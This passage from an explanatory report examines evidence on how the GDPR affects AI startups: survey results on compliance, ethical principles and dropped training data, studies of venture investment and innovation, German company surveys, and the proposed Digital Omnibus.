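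Reason Foundation also quotes the study as stating that some firms with less than $1 million in revenue are exempt from the GDPR. The regulation has no such exemption. *Designing and Developing AI Technologies* notes that Article 2(2) excludes four kinds of processing: activities outside EU law, the member states' foreign and security policy, purely personal or household activities, and law enforcement by public authorities. None depends on revenue. Secure Privacy's *GDPR Exemptions for Startups*, a guide from a compliance vendor, also states that there is no revenue threshold.

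A startup with $200,000 in revenue and personal data from customers in Germany already has to comply with the GDPR. The commentary mistakenly treats small startups as exempt, so it attributes their compliance to investors who expect them to outgrow the exemption soon.

### What the answers leave out

The three GDPR questions in the 2021 questionnaire offered only "yes", "no" and "I don't know or N/A" as answers, so they don't show how much a startup spent on compliance. A startup that hired a full-time lawyer and one that had an engineer work on compliance for a week could both answer that they had reallocated resources.

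The question about deletion has the same weakness, because a firm that reported deleting "some data" could have deleted an old mailing list or half of its training images. Only losing the images would be likely to make a product worse. The data minimisation rule is also meant to cause some deletion. The people in the records may benefit, because a startup that no longer holds their medical histories can't leak them. The survey didn't include these people, so it covers some of the law's burdens but none of its benefits to them.

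According to The Regulatory Review, the 2020 study warned that reallocating resources could harm startups' chances of success and that deleting data could slow innovation. Both effects are plausible, but the survey answers alone don't establish them. In their report on the 2024 survey, Impink and colleagues still listed as a research question whether the GDPR imposes undue costs on AI startups.

### GDPR experience and ethical principles

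In the 2021 survey, Bessen and colleagues also asked startups whether they had a set of ethical AI principles, which typically cover bias, fairness and the use of personal data. Of the 225 startups that replied, 160 were in the analysis, and 93 of those (58%) had principles. More than half of the 93 had dropped training data, turned down business or dismissed an employee because of their principles.

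The table compares startups with and without GDPR experience. The differences come from regressions that adjust for each startup's size, location and likelihood of replying to the survey.

| Outcome | Share of all startups | Difference for startups with GDPR experience (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has ethical AI principles | 58% | +24 | 8 |
| Dropped training data because of them | 21% | +18 | 6 |
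| Turned down business because of them | 23% | +8 | 6 |
| Dismissed an employee because of them | 7% | +5 | 4 |
| Considered diversity when selecting training data | 46% | +12 | 8 |
| Offered training on unconscious bias | 27% | +14 | 7 |

Roughly 28% of startups with GDPR experience had dropped some training data, compared with 9% of the others. The paper's abstract also links GDPR experience to turning down business, but the difference was 8 points, which chance could easily produce in a sample of this size. Startups that collaborated with technology firms to get data, however, were clearly more likely to turn down business.

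Even the result for training data is weaker than it looks, because deleting data to comply with the GDPR is one of the three things that count as GDPR experience. If a startup deletes customers' home addresses to comply with the law and also regards this as following its privacy principles, that one decision counts both as GDPR experience and as dropping training data. The two would then be correlated even if the law had no wider influence on the firm.

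Also, only startups with principles were asked whether they had dropped data, and about 35% of them (33 of 93) had. Startups with GDPR experience were 24 percentage points more likely to have principles, so they would be about 8 points more likely to report dropping data even if the law made no difference to how firms with principles behaved. That accounts for nearly half of the 18-point difference.

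Selection is also a problem. A startup that analyses patient records has more reason to appoint someone to handle privacy, adopt principles and be careful about training data than one that analyses soil. The regressions do not adjust for how sensitive a startup's data are. Cautious founders may also do all of these things whatever the law requires.

Bessen and colleagues found no significant difference between the GDPR's effects on American and European startups, and they note that firms in most developed countries follow the law. But with only 160 startups, the analysis could easily miss a moderate difference.

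### Venture investment before and after May 2018

The surveys can't compare the same startups before and after the GDPR. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, used 21,726 funding deals from Crunchbase to compare investment in technology ventures before and after 25 May 2018. They compared the change in the EU with the change in the US, which cancels out anything that affected both regions equally, such as investors everywhere becoming more cautious.

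They estimated that, relative to the US, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%. The negative effects were particularly widespread among ventures up to three years old. A rough projection from these funding results, rather than a count of jobs, suggested that young EU ventures might have lost between 3,604 and 29,819 jobs.

Their data end in September 2018, about four months after the law began to apply. Some investors may have closed deals early to avoid the uncertainty or waited to see how regulators would behave, and either would cause a temporary drop. But AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* reports that the later version published in *Marketing Science*, which used a second investment database and a longer period, also found a relative fall, of 36%.

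*Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), a review of the evidence by Martin and von Grafenstein, cites estimates of 22% to 25% fewer monthly venture deals and average deals up to 33.8% smaller. Most of the change came from American investors becoming less active in the EU. Venture investment in the EU still grew until 2021, so the estimates describe slower growth than in the US, not an absolute fall during those years.

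The investment studies classify startups by where they are based, whereas the 2020 survey study compared them by whether they had customers in Europe. A Californian startup with German customers must follow the GDPR, yet the investment studies treat it as unaffected, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it is. On the other hand, part of the estimated effect on venture investment could come from an American boom with other causes. Martin and von Grafenstein note that AI investment in the US more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while it stagnated in Europe, and they doubt that the GDPR can explain most of that gap.

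### Effects on innovation

Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the GDPR has, on balance, significantly harmed innovation in Europe, although most of the effects researchers have measured are small. For example, a study of German firms found no fall in total innovation up to 2020. Sales from products new to the market fell 0.9%, while sales from products new only to the firm rose 1.8%.

AI patenting shifted in a similar way. Up to 2021, EU companies patented 1.5% less in data-intensive methods such as deep learning and 1.6% more in methods that need less data. Most of the available estimates end around 2021, so they would miss any effects that built up later.

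A widely cited study of Google's app store found that the entry of new apps fell by half around 2018 and attributed the drop to the GDPR. In their review, Martin and von Grafenstein doubt this explanation, partly because Google was removing low-quality apps and changing its app review process at the time.

Data protection law can also give startups new products to sell. The GDPR helped create a market for software for companies that must track consent, answer erasure requests and document how they process data. Several companies that sell such software have been valued at over $1 billion. But American firms dominate this market, so European startups have gained little from it.

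Martin and von Grafenstein discuss a more favourable result, from Cao and Kretschmer's 2025 study of 11 large US financial companies. Five years after the GDPR began to apply, the companies with a larger share of their market in Europe had invested more in machine learning and introduced more AI innovations that raised revenue. Cao and Kretschmer argue that the law forced these companies to organise and standardise their data, which using AI well also requires.

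Eleven companies are too few for a general conclusion, and the explanation fits large banks better than startups. A bank may have customer records in dozens of old systems and keep postponing the work of connecting them. A startup with ten employees has much less to reorganise, so it pays for compliance but gains less from it.

### What German companies report

Bitkom's *Ten Years of GDPR* (2026) reports surveys of German companies with at least 20 employees. In 2025, 59% considered European data protection rules an international advantage for AI development, and 36% a disadvantage. Yet 69% agreed that data protection makes it difficult to train AI models on enough data, up from 42% in 2023, and 63% agreed that it drives AI developers out of the EU.

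The answers about legal certainty are just as mixed. In 2025, 58% agreed that data protection creates legal certainty for AI development, while 82% said uncertainty about the exact requirements was a challenge. A company can hold both views if it thinks clear rules help win customers' trust but can't tell how the rules apply to its own training data.

These figures are weak evidence about AI startups. The minimum of 20 employees would exclude many of the startups in the 2021 survey, almost half of which had fewer than 11. The respondents also come from all sectors, so many of those giving opinions about AI development have probably never trained a model. Bitkom is a trade association for the digital industry and campaigns for changes to the GDPR.

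The figures are lower for companies' own projects. According to Bitkom, the share of companies that had abandoned AI projects or never started them because of data protection has stayed between 31% and 36% since 2020. In surveys by the research institute ZEW that Martin and von Grafenstein cite, the share of German firms in the information economy reporting that the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI rose from 13% in 2020 to 24% in 2024.

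### The Digital Omnibus

Martin and von Grafenstein, who wrote the 2026 review, disagree about what to do. Martin, a political scientist, wants legislators to loosen the rules on collecting, using and sharing data, and to reconsider purpose limitation and data minimisation. Von Grafenstein, a legal scholar, thinks the law already permits much of what companies believe it forbids, especially in research. He would focus on reducing legal uncertainty and making the rules easier to apply.

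The evidence from startups does not settle this disagreement. A startup may have deleted data because the GDPR required it to, or because nobody at the firm knew whether it was allowed to keep the data. Looser rules would help in the first case and clearer guidance in the second, but the survey question does not distinguish between these reasons.

Martin and von Grafenstein both support parts of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Martin welcomes its clarification of what counts as personal data and its changes to the rules on sensitive data, such as health records. Von Grafenstein supports moving the EU's separate rules on cookies and other data from users' devices into the more flexible GDPR.

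The definition of personal data could matter a great deal to AI startups. Under the Commission's proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the people described in it. A startup that receives customer records without names or other identifying details might then be able to train on them without being subject to the GDPR, even if the customer could still identify the people. In the 2018 survey, about half of the firms that answered the question on data handling already removed identifying information.

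The Omnibus was still a proposal when Bitkom published its report for the GDPR's tenth anniversary in May 2026. The proposed changes to the GDPR can take effect only if the European Parliament and the EU's member states adopt them.
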